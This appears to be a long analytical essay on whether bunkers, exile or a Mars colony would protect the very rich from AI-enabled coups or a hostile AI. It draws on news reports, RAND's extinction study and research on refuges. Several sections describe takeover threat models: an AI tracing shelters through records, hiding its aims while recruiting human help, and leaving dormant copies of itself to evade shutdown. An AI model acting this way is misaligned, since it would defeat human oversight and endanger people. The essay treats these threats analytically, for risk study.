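The other risk the report describes is exclusive access to the strongest AI models. AI companies use these models internally before releasing them, so a few insiders could plan, hack and design weapons with abilities nobody else had. A refuge owner's security team would have prepared for the tools it knew about, and might not be able to stop an attack that used these new abilities.

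All this assumes that armies and ministries hand much of their work to AI, and that nobody else has systems good enough to expose or resist the plot. No one has yet seized a country this way, so the best evidence of how a ruler would treat the very rich comes from governments that relied on people instead of AI.

### Khodorkovsky, the Ritz-Carlton and Jack Ma

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Russia's richest man in 2003, ran the oil company Yukos and gave money to opposition parties. Police arrested his business partner Platon Lebedev that July, which gave Khodorkovsky nearly four months to leave. He went abroad but came back. In October, armed agents boarded his private jet when it stopped in Novosibirsk and arrested him. He spent ten years in prison while the state broke up his company. Leonid Nevzlin, another large shareholder, moved to Israel in 2003. A Russian court sentenced him to life imprisonment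 in his absence, but Israel refused to hand him over. Irish authorities froze about €100 million linked to Khodorkovsky in 2011, but a Dublin court released it in 2016, after he had left prison.

Saudi Arabia gave its richest citizens much less warning. On 4 November 2017, weeks after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman took charge of a new anti-corruption committee, the authorities began arresting princes, ministers and businessmen. They held many of them at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, grounded private jets and froze more than 2,000 domestic bank accounts. The government later said it had recovered $107 billion through settlements with 87 people. Some detainees have alleged beatings.

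Prince al-Waleed bin Talal had large investments in American and European companies, but they did not keep him out of detention. A prisoner can be pressured into signing away property anywhere in the world. A second passport did little for Walid Fitaihi, a physician with American citizenship who remained in custody until August 2019.

Saad Aljabri, a former Saudi intelligence official, had already left and settled in Canada. He kept his freedom, but the Saudi authorities imprisoned two of his adult children. In 2021 Saudi state companies persuaded an Ontario court to freeze his assets worldwide while they sued him for embezzling billions, which he denies.

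China's treatment of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was milder. In October 2020 he criticised financial regulators in a speech. They then halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, days before it was due to raise more than $34 billion. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. He owned a 28,000-acre estate in New York State and later spent months in Tokyo, but neither the estate nor his time abroad protected Ant, whose business was in China. He gave up control of the company in January 2023 and returned to China that March.

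The financier Xiao Jianhua had Canadian citizenship, lived in a Hong Kong hotel and employed a team of bodyguards. Chinese agents apparently took him from the hotel in January 2017 anyway, and a Shanghai court sentenced him to 13 years in prison in 2022.

A foreign home helped Nevzlin and Aljabri because they left in time and their host governments would not send them back. It did much less for relatives and companies still in their home countries. These cases show only how three countries treated a few famous men, so they cannot show how often exile works, and quieter exiles may have done better.

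### What courts and thick doors can delay

A new ruler would probably begin with the owner's money, since freezing it takes only an order to a bank. The owner does not have to be in the country, as the US Treasury showed when it froze a trust it linked to Suleiman Kerimov. The ruler could then ask for the owner's extradition. Many countries refuse to extradite people for political offences, so the ruler would have good reason to accuse the owner of fraud or tax evasion, as Russia did with Khodorkovsky.

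In January 2012, New Zealand police arrived by helicopter at the mansion of the internet entrepreneur Kim Dotcom. They were acting at the request of the United States, which had charged him with copyright crimes and racketeering. He hid in a safe room, but they found him within minutes. He then fought extradition for more than 12 years before the justice minister signed the order in August 2024, and he went to court again to challenge it. The courts protected him for far longer than the room did, but only because both governments respected them. A dictator could threaten the host country with trade sanctions or cyberattacks until it handed someone over without waiting for its courts to rule.

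The ruler could cut off a refuge in territory he controlled. A year's food helps in a siege, but the besiegers may not wait for it to run out. At Waco, Texas, in 1993, the Branch Davidians, a religious group, had large stocks of food. The FBI cut off their electricity and, after 51 days, sent in armoured vehicles with tear gas. The building burned down, and more than 70 people died.

### Finding someone who is hiding

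An owner whose refuge is secret might avoid all this, but he has to stay hidden for as long as the regime lasts. If the chance of discovery is 10% each year, he has about a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years. At 30% each year, that falls to less than 3%. Osama bin Laden had no telephone or internet connection in his house, but the United States found him by following a courier, almost ten years after the attacks of September 2001.

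AI could make such searches much faster. Israel used a classified AI platform to look for Iran's leaders in data from hacked street cameras, payment systems and communications, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer, told the newspaper that AI let Israel use data it could always have obtained but could not process before. Israel had also broken into Iranian databases that listed the leaders' fallback sites. A billionaire's refuge appears in planning files, contractors' invoices and land records, which are often much easier to get than those databases.

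Guards can reveal a refuge as well as threaten its owner. On 16 June 2025, during a 12-day war with Israel, Iran's top officials met in a bunker 100 feet under a mountainside in Tehran. Deccan Herald's *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, explains that the officials had left their phones behind, but Israel tracked their bodyguards' phones to the meeting. An Israeli official called the large security teams "a weakness that we imposed on them". ProPublica reports that Israel also sent Iranian commanders a fake message calling them to an underground meeting, then destroyed the bunker.

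Most of these details come from unnamed officials, who may want their methods to look flawless. *What we know about Khamenei's killing one week on* (Bar, 2026) quotes a former French officer who calls covert operations "a major communications battleground". The accounts also conflict. The *New York Times* reports that General Amir Ali Hajizadeh died in a bunker, while the Inquirer's source says he had moved from an office to an apartment.

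Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had a network of tunnels and bunkers under his compound in Tehran, but he was above ground when an Israeli strike killed him on 28 February 2026. He could have sheltered in the bunkers, though President Trump said there was "not a thing he, or the other leaders" could have done, Fortune (2026) reported. Khamenei had reportedly retreated to a bunker during the war of June 2025, according to Al-Monitor (2026). His survival then is weak evidence that the bunker protected him, because the Inquirer says Israel had considered striking him and his closest advisers but set the idea aside to concentrate on nuclear sites. Few people are willing to live underground for months, and a refuge owner hiding from a permanent regime might have to do so for decades.

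### What the bombs did at Fordow

Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, lies beneath nearly 90 metres of rock. On 22 June 2025, American B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs on it. Each bomb weighs about 30,000 pounds, and only the United States has them.

The science journalist Geoff Brumfiel used a published equation to check news graphics that showed the bomb boring through 60 metres of ground. In Michigan Public's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target* (2025), he calculated that it would penetrate 80 metres of silty clay but only 7.9 metres of medium-strength rock. By that estimate, no single bomb could have come close to reaching the plant through the mountain.

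The planners of the attack on Fordow aimed at its ventilation shafts instead. General Dan Caine, the senior US military officer, described the attack in a briefing published in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025). Iran had covered the shafts with concrete a few days earlier. At each of two shafts, the first bomb was to break the concrete cap, the next four were to fall down the shaft and explode inside, and the sixth was a spare. Caine said that all the bombs went where they were supposed to go. Two specialists had studied Fordow for more than 15 years and had watched Iran dig it.

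The damage is still in dispute. Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. Fortune (2025) reported that a leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency found that Fordow's entrance had collapsed but its underground infrastructure had survived. A later US assessment, reported by NBC News and summarised by The Jerusalem Post, found that the strikes had mostly destroyed one of the three sites. Officials thought they had set back enrichment at Fordow by as much as two years. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought it extremely unlikely that Fordow's centrifuges had survived. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) compares estimates of the delay to Iran's whole nuclear programme, which range from months to many years.

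Inspectors could settle much of this, but Iran had still not let them back into any of the bombed sites by November 2026 (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that there was no evidence of repairs (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026).

The difference between these assessments would matter less for people in a shelter than for centrifuges. If Caine is right, blast and pressure tore through the tunnels and would have killed anyone there. If the leaked assessment is right, people might have survived the explosions but could have been sealed in without fresh air. Something similar happened to the officials in the Tehran bunker. Israel dropped six bombs around its two entrances, killing guards outside but nobody inside. The power failed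 and the room filled with smoke and dust. President Masoud Pezeshkian dug towards a small hole in the debris, and the officials crawled out one at a time.

Greater depth does help. Raymond Jeanloz, who worked on a 2005 study of earth-penetrating weapons, told Brumfiel that digging deeper is cheaper than building a bomb to reach the same depth. Iran seems to agree, since the Institute for Science and International Security found that it was still building tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, a site that showed no sign of attack in June 2025. But a deep shelter still needs air, power and a way out, and a private one rarely has much rock above it. Ordinary 2,000-pound penetrating bombs can go through almost 2 metres of reinforced concrete. A police team with cutting tools and a few days to work could open the door of most private bunkers, so a ruler would not need an air force.

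### A coup in one country

If someone seized power in a single medium-sized country, an early exit would probably work for most owners. The host government would have little reason to fear the new ruler, who would also struggle to reach money already held abroad. The owner would need to bring close relatives and to have sold much of the business beforehand. Assassins could still follow him abroad, as when Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in 2018, but a guarded house in a well-policed city would protect him better than an isolated estate.

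However, the people whose refuges attract the most attention are Americans, and most of their wealth is in American companies. The United States also has many of the strongest AI systems. A coup there would threaten people well beyond its borders.

### Rule by a dominant power

A lead in AI could make one government or company too powerful for any other state to resist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason why even a small lead might grow. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, one a year behind the other. If both economies grow by 10% a year, the leader's stays 10% larger. If annual growth doubles each year, from 10% to 20%, 40% and then 80%, the leader's economy becomes 80% larger within three years, although the other country is still only a year behind. The leader could also use its lead to secure scarce minerals and sites for power stations. If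 other countries had automated their armies, the leader might even take control of those armies by hacking.

A host government would then have to decide whether one billionaire was worth a confrontation it would lose. Countries already make this calculation. In July 2013 several European governments closed their airspace to the plane of Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, because they suspected the American leaker Edward Snowden was aboard. Snowden was in Russia, which gave him asylum. Russia is a nuclear-armed rival of the United States, and a ruler with an overwhelming lead in AI might leave no such rivals.

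New Zealand is a particularly doubtful refuge from an American ruler, because it shares intelligence with the United States and depends on trade. Argentina and Uruguay are only somewhat better. An owner might be safer living modestly under another name than on a large estate with its own power supply and a dozen guards, though AI surveillance could eventually find him too. His best hope might be that the ruler did not care about him, since a billionaire who had lost his companies and stayed out of politics would be little threat.

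### When the owner takes part

Some refuge owners might be on the winning side. *AI-Enabled Coups* lists the heads of leading AI companies among the people best placed to seize power, because they could control how the systems are trained and who uses them. If one of them succeeded, the police and the army would protect him, so he would not need to hide from them.

A refuge owner who only helped someone else seize power would be less safe than one who seized it. Boris Berezovsky used his influence over a Russian television channel to help Vladimir Putin win the presidency in 2000. The two men fell out within months, and Berezovsky fled to Britain, which granted him asylum and refused to extradite him. Rulers have usually had to keep some powerful allies in order to govern. A ruler whose AI systems did the allies' work could get rid of them more easily, unless an ally still controlled the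 systems.

Plotters can also fail. Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison in September 2025 for trying to stay in power after losing an election. A house abroad could be very useful to an owner who had joined a failed coup, if he got there before he was arrested and the host country let him stay.

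## Would any refuge withstand a hostile AI?

At a *Wall Street Journal* conference in October 2023, a journalist asked Sam Altman whether AI worried him so much that he had a bunker. He said he had "structures" but would not call them a bunker, and added that "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong," according to Business Insider. He took the danger seriously, and had that year endorsed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

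Whether he was right depends on what "goes wrong" means. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate the chance of AI "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the same three outcomes and adds that people who had permanently lost control might still be alive and even prosperous. A bunker could be very useful after a collapse, but it would be no use to an owner who still had food, electricity and a pleasant house and had lost all influence over the future. For extinction, the question is whether an AI could kill everyone, including the people in bunkers.

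### How an AI could defeat a hidden shelter

A hostile AI could find most private refuges through the same planning files, invoices and land records that would help a new ruler. If it had broken into enough government and company computers, it could also check old satellite images and bulk orders of dried food. Even an owner who buys through a shell company and pays in cash can't delete photographs of the excavation from other people's archives.

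In an anonymous essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, A. Nobody applies this argument to billionaires, claiming that the AI will have any existing record of a hiding place. That is too strong, since some records are on paper and some people never write down what they know. But a hiding place is hard to keep secret when dozens of builders know about it.

The AI would also not need to hurry. Fallout decays, epidemics end and dictators die, so people hiding from them can hope to outlast them, but software does not age. An AI could leave a shelter alone until the food ran out or the guards turned on the owner. Even if the chance of discovery were only 2% a year, the occupants would have about a 36% chance of staying hidden for 50 years. They might never know whether it was safe to come out.

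An AI could also harm people in a shelter without finding it, by changing the world outside. Bunker occupants still depend on outside air, groundwater and a climate in which crops grow. An AI could ruin these as a side effect of its own projects, for example if it kept building nuclear power stations to run them. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. If today's energy use doubled a little more than nine times, the waste heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, and the planet would eventually warm by at least 6°C. Digging deeper would not help much, because rock gets hotter with depth and a bunker has to get rid of its own heat. Nobody knows whether an AI could expand industry that far, but if it did, the refuge would fail the last of the six conditions, because its owner would have no tolerable world to return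 to.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares assume

The best-known case for expecting no survivors is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, they argue that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with "anything remotely like current techniques". A largely favourable *Book Review* stresses that they mean the title literally, though the reviewer considers that outcome probable rather than certain.

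For bunkers to be useless, four things have to be true:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.
2. Its goals conflict with human survival.
3. It wins the conflict.
4. What it does next leaves nowhere for people to live.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that the authors expect loss of control by default, which covers the first two points. On the third, the publisher's description at Schweitzer Online says the contest "wouldn't even be close".

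The third and fourth premises matter most to a refuge owner. A shelter could still be useful to him if the AI might lose, or if it might win and ignore a few people underground. Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Events in that earlier period could help the owner, because a weaker AI might try to take over too early and fail, causing damage that shelters can handle and alerting everyone to the danger.

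The third premise is plausible for a system that is far more capable than every government and army combined. The fourth is less certain, because killing all of humanity is harder than overpowering it, and a system could overpower humanity without trying to kill everyone.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the American policy institute RAND, examines whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would want to. A catastrophe that left any survivors did not count. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

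Nuclear war did not meet that standard. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and live too far apart. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to make all farmland radioactive.

The team found disease more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Deliberately designed pathogens might come closer to killing everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach each of them. The report itself is more cautious. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers write that they could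 not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

Climate change caused by carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable, but certain industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a "true extinction threat", though it was unclear to them how an AI would play a key part in causing it.

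In all three scenarios, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant machinery, persuade people to help it while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after the people who maintained it died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident.

RAND's findings are more reassuring about humanity's survival than about any one bunker owner's. If 800,000 people survive out of eight billion, each person's chance is one in 10,000. Humanity would survive because people are scattered across so many islands, valleys and ice stations that an attacker would miss some of them, but a bunker is only one place. The researchers studied each method of attack mainly on its own, though they acknowledged that an attacker might combine several and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

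The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that the study had overlooked the possibility of an AI taking control before causing extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. A reader objected that the reply gave no concrete example of how this would happen. The objection is fair, but the main point holds, because a system that already ran the world's factories and police could overcome most of the obstacles RAND identified much more easily.

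Rotterdam is also a useful comparison for someone in hiding, because survival under the occupation of the Netherlands depended on whether the occupiers were looking for you. Most Dutch people lived through it, so losing control did not mean that everyone died. But the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, and thorough population registers helped them find their victims.

### An AI that fails or ignores survivors

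An AI might spare people because it needed them. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would destroy the system it depends on, because people maintain the power grid and make the chips. Much of their skill is local and hard to copy. The AI might learn to do the work itself, but it would have to test its replacement for the whole supply chain first or risk its survival on untried skills. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. According to The Spectator, their book says a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first.

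An AI's need for human workers is a good reason to expect a delay, perhaps of many years, but the protection would end once robots could do all the work. Even before then, it would do little for a retired investor in a bunker, because the AI would need people with skills such as electrical work and chip engineering.

An AI might also be indifferent to survivors. The 1.7 hectares that would feed 20 people are about one ten-billionth of the world's land, so an AI would lose almost nothing by leaving them alone. A. Nobody replies that even a tiny risk from survivors would be worth eliminating. But searching every cave and island also takes resources, and an AI might not consider the risk large enough to justify the search. That would depend on how difficult the search is and how dangerous the survivors look. A family growing potatoes would seem harmless compared with the former head of an AI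 company, who might know how to build a rival system. Indifference would also protect people only until the AI had another use for the land, water or air.

Humans might stop a hostile AI partway through an attack. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely damaging from those in which it would be impossible. In the damaging cases, governments would cut the AI off from the data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots it depends on. If the AI was actively resisting, they might first isolate particular systems, then shut down networks, and finally switch off power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

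A private refuge would be far more useful here than Altman's answer implies, because the owner's immediate problem would be a blackout that his own government had ordered, and blackouts are what a well-stocked refuge handles best. The shutdown could last a long time, though. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices and restart when the power returned, so officials would have to eliminate it before restoring services. They might also want to inspect any private site still running its own computers.

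Some losses of control would involve no hostile AI. Gruetzemacher gives the example of many AI systems competing for energy or money faster than people can intervene. Automatic cut-offs, like those that halt trading when share prices crash, could end such an incident quickly. A refuge owner who stayed at home with a few weeks' supplies would probably be fine.

Gruetzemacher hopes that better engineering can make it possible, though with heavy losses, to stop a hostile AI in some cases where this is now impossible. For example, people could be able to shut down power stations by physical means that no software can override. That would improve a refuge owner's chances more than another metre of concrete, because he can only wait for rescue if people outside can still defeat the AI.

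### Refuges meant to save humanity

A small number of academic papers cover how a refuge could keep the human species alive, a much higher standard than the private market sets. In the two that discuss hostile AI most directly, Beckstead and, separately, Turchin and Green conclude that a refuge would not be enough.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2008 that a refuge for as few as 100 people could make human survival more likely in many disasters. One hundred people cannot run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so he proposed filling the refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and their tools. Jebari (2015), in *Existential risks*, recommended underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied as a precaution against unforeseen disasters, just as engineers add barriers to a system without knowing exactly how it will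 fail.

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) describes an ideal refuge that does not depend on the Earth's surface at all, whether it is underground, underwater or in space. It should be secret, permanently inhabited and pleasant enough that people want to live there, and should hold seeds, tools and a library. The paper's summary does not mention AI.

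Beckstead (2015) was more sceptical in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, arguing that a refuge matters to humanity only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when nobody else could. Most disasters are either too small, leaving plenty of survivors elsewhere, or too large for a refuge to help. He put runaway AI and alien invasion in the second group, which he called "overkill", because such a powerful enemy could easily destroy survivors. He gave this only a couple of sentences, so it is more a judgement than a finding. He also noted that the world already has unintentional refuges, including submarines and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples.

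Submarines are probably the best hiding places that exist today. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green considered what would happen if the US Navy replaced the 24 missiles on an Ohio-class submarine, which together weigh 1,416 tonnes, with the same weight of food and equipment. A crew of 155 using 5 kilograms each per day could live on these supplies for 1,827 days, or five years, which is also about as long as the vessel could go without an overhaul in port. They think one crew might be enough to restart the human population, since groups of around 70 appear to have settled Polynesia and the Americas.

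Even so, Turchin and Green regard a malicious superintelligence as "always overkill". They are more hopeful about a lesser AI disaster, in which a computer virus with some AI abilities turns the world's robots against people. Such an attack would end when the machines ran short of energy and replacement parts, and people in a submarine in a remote part of the ocean could wait until then.

A well-stocked family bunker falls well short of these designs:

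| | Refuge for humanity | Family bunker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 or more, mostly of childbearing age | About 20, of all ages |
| Supplies | Five years on the converted submarine | About one year |
| Occupied | All the time | A few weeks a year |
| Location | Secret, or able to move | In planning files and land records |
| Needs from outside | As little as possible | Air, groundwater, sunlight and spare parts |
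| Skills | Farming, hunting, medicine, repairs | Business, security, perhaps a mechanic |

Some of these gaps matter less to an owner who only wants his family to live out their own lives, since he does not need 100 people to avoid inbreeding. Some companies also sell larger shelters. Beckstead reports that one of them, Radius Engineering, advertised models for up to 200 adults and stays of up to five years. As advertised, these come close to the converted submarine, except that they can't move.

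### Four scenarios, from a pandemic to extermination

A refuge could do a lot to protect people from an engineered pandemic, whether an AI released the disease or people used AI to design it, because a virus does not search for people. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a case study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who found that China and Western Australia both served as successful refuges during the first two years of Covid-19. Neither is a bunker, and China is not remote. The main difficulty for a family is timing, since a disease that spreads before it causes symptoms could arrive with the owner or a guard. If the chance of timely warning is 60% and each of the other five conditions has an 85% chance, the refuge works about 27% of the time. For a family that already lives there and sees few visitors, the figure is about 52%.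 If the disease killed nearly everyone it infected, either chance would be a great improvement over having no refuge.

A nuclear war triggered by AI, for example by feeding false data to military commanders, would be the AI catastrophe closest to what bunker builders originally had in mind. Beckstead cites a 1979 estimate that between 35% and 77% of Americans would die within 30 days of an all-out war with the Soviet Union, so millions would survive that long without a private refuge. An owner in a stocked shelter far from any target would probably have a 90% chance of surviving the first month. But the owner might not reach the shelter in time, since a missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and food could run out if a nuclear winter ruined several harvests. An owner who was already there might have an even chance of surviving both the war and its aftermath. These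 estimates assume that the AI does nothing more to harm survivors after the war.

In a partial takeover, an AI controls some data centres, factories or territory while people fight to get them back. For the owner, this could resemble a long blackout, in which his refuge would do fairly well, or a manhunt, in which it would do badly. His chances of survival might be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Being unimportant would help more than being rich, because a chief executive who could authorise the shutdown of the AI's servers would be one of the first people it looked for. Locks, pumps and air filters that work by hand would also help more than wealth, because the AI could not take control of them by breaking into the refuge's software.

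Altman's answer fits the last scenario, in which an AI far more capable than people is determined to kill them all. A private refuge would then have well below a 1% chance of saving its owner, and only because the AI might make a mistake. A wealthy owner could buy a deeper shelter or even a submarine, but these would mostly delay death by a few months or years. That delay would save the people inside only if somebody elsewhere could still defeat the AI.

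## Could Mars serve as a backup against AI?

Elon Musk argues that people should settle Mars so that some would survive a disaster on Earth. In May 2025 he told Fox News that a colony was essential to "ensure the long-term survival of civilization", according to UnHerd (2025). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that in an interview with the magazine *Tablet* in late 2026, he named natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI as threats to humanity.

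A little arithmetic shows when a second planet helps. Let p be the chance that a disaster kills everyone on Earth, q the chance that the same disaster also reaches Mars, and r the chance that a colony it does not reach dies out anyway once Earth is gone. The chance of losing everyone on both planets is

p × (q + (1 − q) × r)

In an illustrative case, an AI disaster has a 10% chance of killing everyone on Earth, and a Mars colony that escapes it has a 50% chance of dying out anyway. If the disaster has only a 5% chance of spreading to the colony, the colony cuts the risk of human extinction from 10% to about 5%. If that chance is 95%, the risk falls only to 9.75%. A colony that cannot survive without Earth would barely reduce the risk, even if the disaster never spread. Musk's argument therefore depends on the colony being self-sufficient and the disaster staying on Earth.

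### What Hassabis told Musk

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made the best-known objection to using Mars as a refuge from AI. In 2012 he visited SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and talked with Musk in the factory canteen. Accounts differ on which of them brought up AI.

Hassabis gives his own version in Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025). When Musk told him he wanted Mars as a "backup planet", Hassabis asked what would happen if AI was what went wrong. He said an AI could easily get to Mars "through our communication systems or whatever it was". Musk, who had not thought of that, sat in silence for a minute and then seemed to agree.

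Maureen Dowd told the story differently in *Vanity Fair* in 2017, in a passage that Taylor reprints. In her version, Musk raised the danger himself, saying that people needed Mars as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis was amused and replied that the AI would follow them. Dowd adds that Musk believes that in some scenarios it wouldn't.

In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk lists war, an asteroid and the collapse of civilisation as threats, and Hassabis tells him to add AI. Musk falls silent, then invests $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. Gizmodo Australia retells a *New York Times* version in which Musk mainly wants to escape overpopulation.

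Only Hassabis's account is first-hand, and he gave it 13 years later, in a story that makes him look clever. Isaacson's version quotes Hassabis, so it doesn't independently support his account. Dowd's version may draw more on Musk. The objection is equally strong whoever raised the subject.

### Did Musk stop believing in Mars?

Peter Thiel told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that "2024 is the year Elon stopped believing in Mars". In quotations published in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn’t Understand His Own Robot Revolution*, Thiel recalls telling Musk over dinner in 2024 that he wanted to leave the country if Donald Trump lost the election. Musk answered that there was "nowhere to go". Two hours later, at home, it occurred to Thiel that Musk would not have said that if he still believed in Mars.

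Thiel heard Musk's remark himself at the dinner, but the loss of faith is his inference. His claim was also narrower than most headlines suggested. He thought Musk still believed in Mars as a technical project but had given up on it as a place to build a different society, because the American government and "woke" AI would follow the settlers there. Thiel also repeated the Hassabis story, which he knew only second-hand, and UnHerd presents it as the cause of Musk's change of heart. The two events were 12 years apart, so this explanation holds only if Hassabis's remark took a very long time to affect Musk, as Thiel suggested.

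In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk why a rogue AI would not follow people to Mars, since Grok, the AI model made by his company xAI, would be on the ship with them. Musk said he was not sure AI was the main risk he was worried about. He said the important thing was to spread consciousness and intelligence, and that nearly all future intelligence would be AI. When Patel asked whether AIs on Mars would therefore carry on if something happened to the humans, Musk said yes, but added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride".

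This argument treats Mars as a backup for intelligence in general rather than a bolt-hole for people, so the backup could succeed even if every human died. In 2023, by contrast, Musk had told Isaacson in a conversation about the dangers of AI that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing".

### How many people a colony would need

Musk usually says that a self-sufficient city on Mars would need about a million people. His test is whether the colony would survive if ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason. A colony that lacked a single essential item, even a vitamin, would fail that test. In a 2014 interview with *Aeon*, he said a million might be too few, because settlers would have to recreate the whole industrial base in a much harsher place.

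The lowest well-known estimate for a colony cut off from Earth is 110 people. Jean-Marc Salotti, a French engineering professor, published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2020. His model compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours the settlers have. A larger group needs less work per person, because one furnace or water plant can serve everybody. A simpler equation shows the idea:

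n = b / (h − a)

Here n is the smallest group that can get all the work done, h is the hours each person can work in a year, a is the hours of work each extra person adds, such as growing their food, and b is the hours of work needed however many people there are. If h is 2,000, a is 1,500 and b is 55,000, n is 110. If a rises by a fifth, to 1,800, n rises to 275. If each person adds more work than they can do, no number of settlers is enough. Since nobody has farmed or smelted metal on Mars, a is largely a guess. Salotti also assumes that the settlers start with suitable equipment and can make what they need from local materials with fairly simple technology.

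Other estimates measure different things. In 2023, researchers at George Mason University simulated a Mars settlement and found that 22 people could keep it going with regular supplies from Earth. In 2010, the novelist Charles Stross asked how many people it takes to maintain today's technology, and suggested that a Mars colony would need to start with a hundred million.

Computer chips show why the range is so wide. The chipmaker TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people and depends on specialised suppliers in many countries. A town of 110 could not make its own chips, so it would have to store decades of spares or run its air supply without computers. A base that relied on deliveries might survive for a few years after a catastrophe on Earth, until it ran out of some small part it needed.

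Robots could reduce the number of people a Mars colony needs, perhaps by a lot. But a colony that replaced most of its workers with AI would depend on the technology it was meant to protect against.

### What nobody knows about living there

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and her husband, the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith, reviewed the research on space settlement for their book *A City on Mars* (2023). They began as enthusiasts but concluded that nobody knows enough to start settling space.

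The largest biological unknown is reproduction. Nobody has conceived or given birth in space, and animal research is limited. Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's. Only the 12 astronauts who walked on the Moon have spent time in gravity between zero and Earth's, and none stayed much longer than three days. Astronauts in orbit can lose 1% or more of the mineral in their weight-bearing bones each month. Martian gravity might do much less harm, or it might still be too weak for a pregnancy or a growing child. If colonists couldn't raise healthy children there, the colony would protect humanity for only one lifetime.

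The ecological gap is nearly as bad. Biosphere 2, still the main large test of a sealed habitat, ran short of food and oxygen. At Biosphere 2's area per person, a million settlers would need a sealed complex of about 1,590 square kilometres, slightly larger than Greater London. Mars gets less than half as much sunlight as Earth, so the farms might have to be even bigger or use lamps.

The astrophysicist Adam Becker is blunter. "The gravity is too low. The radiation is too high," he says in The Nerd Reich's *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, adding that there is no air and that the soil is poisonous. Settlers could deal with some of this by living under several metres of soil to block radiation and washing out the toxic salts before planting. The Weinersmiths' case is more persuasive because it holds even if all these problems can be solved. They want much more research first,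 including larger versions of Biosphere 2, and that could take decades.

### An AI could arrive by radio

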